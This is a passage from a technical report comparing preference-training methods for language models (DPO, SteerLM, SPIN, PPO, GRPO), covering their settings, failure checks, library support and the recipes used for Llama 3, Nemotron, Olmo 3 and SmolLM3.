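### Settings and their ranges

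The table shows each method's main settings, with values from the runs described in this report and from OpenRLHF's PPO example. GRPO has no critic to tune but adds another setting, the number of responses per prompt. DeepSeek used 64 when it introduced the method in 2024.

| Method | Main settings | Values |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β, learning rate, epochs | β from 0.0003 to 0.1; learning rate from 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup>; 1 to 7 epochs |
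| Iterative DPO | as DPO, plus responses per prompt and rounds | 10 responses per prompt in the HelpSteer2 study |
| SteerLM | attributes, scale, default string, epochs | scales of 0–4 and 0–9; about 2 or 3 epochs |
| SteerLM 2.0 | as SteerLM, plus responses per prompt, rounds and the spread of the scorer's predictions | 10 responses, 2 rounds |
| SPIN | λ, learning rate, epochs per round, rounds | λ of 0.1, then 5.0; 1 or 2 epochs; 1 to 5 rounds |
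| PPO | KL penalty, clipping range, batch sizes, learning rates for the policy and the critic | KL penalty of 0.003 or 0.01; policy learning rate from 10<sup>−7</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| GRPO | as PPO without the critic's settings, plus responses per prompt | 64 responses per prompt |

DPO has few settings, but it was not easy to use at first. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that the paper came out in May 2023 but people needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. A team starting now can copy those settings. Hugging Face's defaults are a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> and three epochs. That learning rate is a reasonable starting value but not a safe choice for every model. It is twice Zephyr's and ten times the one in NVIDIA's reproduction.

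Noisy labels call for another setting. OpenRLHF's DPO script includes conservative DPO (cDPO), which assumes that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong:

$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The margin, Δ, is the difference between the two implicit rewards. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference is 90%, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin. The extra term adds almost no computation, but the team has to guess the error rate, ε.

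SteerLM has the fewest numerical settings to tune during training because its policy stage is SFT. Developers put more of their work into choosing the attributes and a default string of attribute values. They can test different strings on the finished model, which takes much less compute than another training run, but changing the attributes requires new ratings, a new scorer and a new policy.

### Failures that the training curves hide

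Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announces the first stable release of its TRL library, describes training as "still too often driven by vibes". People see the loss fall, like a few sample answers and conclude that the run is working. Each method can fail while its usual curves look healthy:

| Method | Encouraging sign | Possible problem | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | loss falls and most pairs have the right order | chosen responses become less likely | average implicit reward of the chosen responses |
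| Iterative DPO | average score rises each round | policy learns the scorer's biases | response length and a second judge |
| SteerLM | SFT loss falls | policy ignores the attribute string | loss with correct and with shuffled strings |
| SPIN | margin grows | policy learns the dataset's style, or its mistakes | independent tests after each round |
| PPO | reward rises | policy exploits the reward model | KL divergence, length and people's judgement |
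| GRPO | run continues without errors | every response in a group earns the same reward | spread of rewards within groups |

In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the loss and the margin both looked fine, and the only sign of the problem was the chosen response's negative implicit reward. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically works by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely. A slightly negative reward for chosen responses is therefore no reason to stop training, but if it falls steadily, it is worth reading some of the model's answers.

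The default settings of Hugging Face's DPO code make training problems easy to miss. The code doesn't evaluate the model during training or send metrics to a tracking service, and it saves a checkpoint only every 500 updates. A run as short as NVIDIA's reproduction of Zephyr, which lasted 300 updates, would leave no intermediate checkpoint to return to.

For SteerLM, the check that needs the least compute is to measure the loss on held-out responses twice, first with their own attribute strings and then with strings from other responses. If the two losses are the same, the policy has not learned to use the strings. A difference shows only that the strings affect the policy's predictions, so a team should also generate responses with high and low attribute settings and rate them with the scorer.

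PPO and GRPO have more metrics to monitor. OpenRLHF records the size of the policy's and the critic's gradients and the time each step spends on generation, training and sending weights. A sudden increase in generation time may be the first sign that the policy has started to write much longer answers. Hugging Face plans to add explicit warnings based on such measurements. One example is a warning that a group's rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.01, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Another is a warning that the policy's probability ratios leave the clipping range in 43% of updates, which suggests that the learning rate is too high.

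### Library support in late 2026

The documentation of four maintained libraries lists the following:

| Method | TRL | OpenRLHF | verl | NeMo RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | stable | yes | yes | yes |
| DPO | stable | yes | not listed | yes |
| DPO on newly generated responses | experimental | not listed | separate recipe | not listed |
| SteerLM | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
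| SPIN | not listed | not listed | only a different method under this name | not listed |
| PPO | experimental | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO | stable | yes | yes | yes |

PPO's position in developer software has slipped since 2023. In Hugging Face's *TRL*, the DPO and GRPO trainers are stable, while the PPO trainer is experimental and may change without notice. Hugging Face decides which methods to make stable by weighing how many people use them against the work of maintaining them. NVIDIA's NeMo RL added PPO later than GRPO and DPO. Its *Algorithms* page for version 0.6.0 lists GRPO and DPO but not PPO, which appears on the page for version 0.7.0.

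In March 2026, Hugging Face also rated the work of setting up each library. It rated this as low for its own library, TRL, which can run on a single GPU, high for OpenRLHF and very high for verl. OpenRLHF and verl both need Ray, a system that schedules jobs across machines, and verl also needs a separate generation engine. The ranking reverses for very large models, since verl can split a model in three ways at once and has run one with 671 billion parameters, while TRL has no built-in way to split individual layers across GPUs.

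verl's documentation has a page for SPIN, but the method it describes is online DPO. In verl's *Recipe*, the policy writes several responses to each mathematics problem and a rule ranks them, so both the chosen and the rejected response come from the policy, whereas the original SPIN takes the chosen one from a dataset. The developers present their version as a step towards the changing target that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 to get past the quality limit of a fixed dataset. That may well be a better method for mathematics, but results from it don't say anything about how well SPIN works.

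Developers can build SPIN and the original SteerLM with standard tools when a library has no entry for them. One round of SPIN needs an inference engine, a short script that builds the pairs and an ordinary DPO run. Hugging Face's software uses the starting policy as the reference model by default, as SPIN requires in each round. For SteerLM, a team can add the attribute strings to its data and use any SFT trainer. The scorer takes a little more work, because standard reward-model trainers expect preference pairs instead of ratings. The 2023 design avoids this because its scorer writes the scores as text. SteerLM 2.0 is harder to rebuild because none of the four libraries includes its loss.

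### The end of NeMo-Aligner

The NeMo-Aligner toolkit (Shen et al.) supported all three alternatives, and NVIDIA published guides for using it with DPO, SteerLM, SteerLM 2.0 and SPIN, as well as PPO and REINFORCE. But it has not been actively maintained since 15 May 2025, and its repository became read-only on 19 November 2025. NVIDIA recommends NeMo RL instead, citing its integration with Hugging Face, support for large models and use of Ray.

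NVIDIA did not carry SteerLM and SPIN over to NeMo RL. Version 0.7.0 lists SFT, DPO, reward models, PPO, GRPO and two relatives of GRPO, plus methods that train a model on a stronger model's predictions. NVIDIA's notice doesn't explain why the two were left out. For SteerLM, the reason may be that its advantage over SFT shrank once the SFT data was good, as described in the previous section. A team can still run the old code, but it would have to keep old versions of the surrounding software and fix any problems itself.

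### DPO in Llama 3

Published training recipes show which methods from research papers developers have adopted. Only some companies and institutes describe their training, so the recipes don't show how common a method is at closed laboratories.

Meta was the most influential early adopter of DPO. Its 2024 report on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes six rounds of post-training on models of up to 405 billion parameters. In each round, Meta used a reward model to select the best of several responses to each prompt and used the selected responses in SFT. It then trained the model with DPO, mainly on the newest human preference pairs, which compared responses from the best models of earlier rounds. Meta also tried online methods such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

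Llama 3's training still used a reward model and repeated generation of new responses. It dropped the critic and generation inside the training loop, which are the hardest parts to operate at 405 billion parameters.

Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. The first adds an SFT term for the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, to stop its probability from falling. The second leaves formatting tokens out of the loss. Both responses in a pair end with the same marker, so DPO pushes the marker's probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspected that this conflict made its models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Neither problem is visible in the average loss.

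### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA invented SteerLM but later turned to other methods. In 2023 it released separate SFT, RLHF and SteerLM versions of an 8-billion-parameter chat model named Nemotron-3. For Nemotron-4 340B in 2024, it used SFT, then DPO, then three rounds of Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), a method related to DPO that also uses the difference between two responses' rewards. According to NVIDIA's report, DPO treats all rejected responses alike, even those nearly as good as the chosen one, so the model can unlearn good answers. During long DPO runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, so NVIDIA also added an SFT term to the loss.

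NVIDIA used the data it collected for SteerLM for longer than it used the training method. The reward model for Nemotron-4 340B predicts the five HelpSteer2 attributes, so ratings collected for SteerLM guided a variant of DPO. Later in 2024, NVIDIA released the model it had trained with REINFORCE in its HelpSteer2-Preference study as Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Instruct. The Nemotron 3 family, which began in December 2025 and is unrelated to the 2023 model of almost the same name, relies on reinforcement learning after SFT. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano with verifiable rewards on many kinds of task at once, then applied RLHF with GRPO.

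### DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning

Other open developers kept DPO as a middle stage of training. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models of 2025, the Allen Institute for AI used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses and one with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones, so the pairs needed no human judgement. Further SFT on the larger model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it, much as in the Zephyr experiments two years earlier. Reinforcement learning also produced better results starting from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

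Hugging Face used a similar mix of Qwen3 models to make reasoning pairs for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from July 2025, but stopped after preference training. It replaced the DPO loss with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which is designed to raise the probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones separately, instead of only widening the gap between them. The developers found APO more stable and got higher scores with it in their own tests. In TRL, switching from DPO to APO means changing one option.

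The stages in these recipes seem to have different roles. SFT teaches the format and most of the behaviour, DPO learns from comparisons with little compute, and developers reserve reinforcement learning for tasks where new attempts are worth the compute needed to generate them. With a model such as SmolLM3, developers can stop after DPO if they lack the resources for reinforcement learning.

By 2026, much of the effort had shifted to the third stage. In Hugging Face's account of the field, PPO was the standard method at first, followed by DPO and then by methods such as GRPO that score answers with programs. Among the 2026 models mentioned earlier, the Cantonese models of Cheng and colleagues were trained with SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the reports on Reflection's Beam model and Motif 3 describe large asynchronous reinforcement learning runs. But DPO is still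 used for newer kinds of model. In August 2026, verl's developers added it to VeRL-Omni, their software for models that handle text, images and sound, to train Qwen3-Omni.
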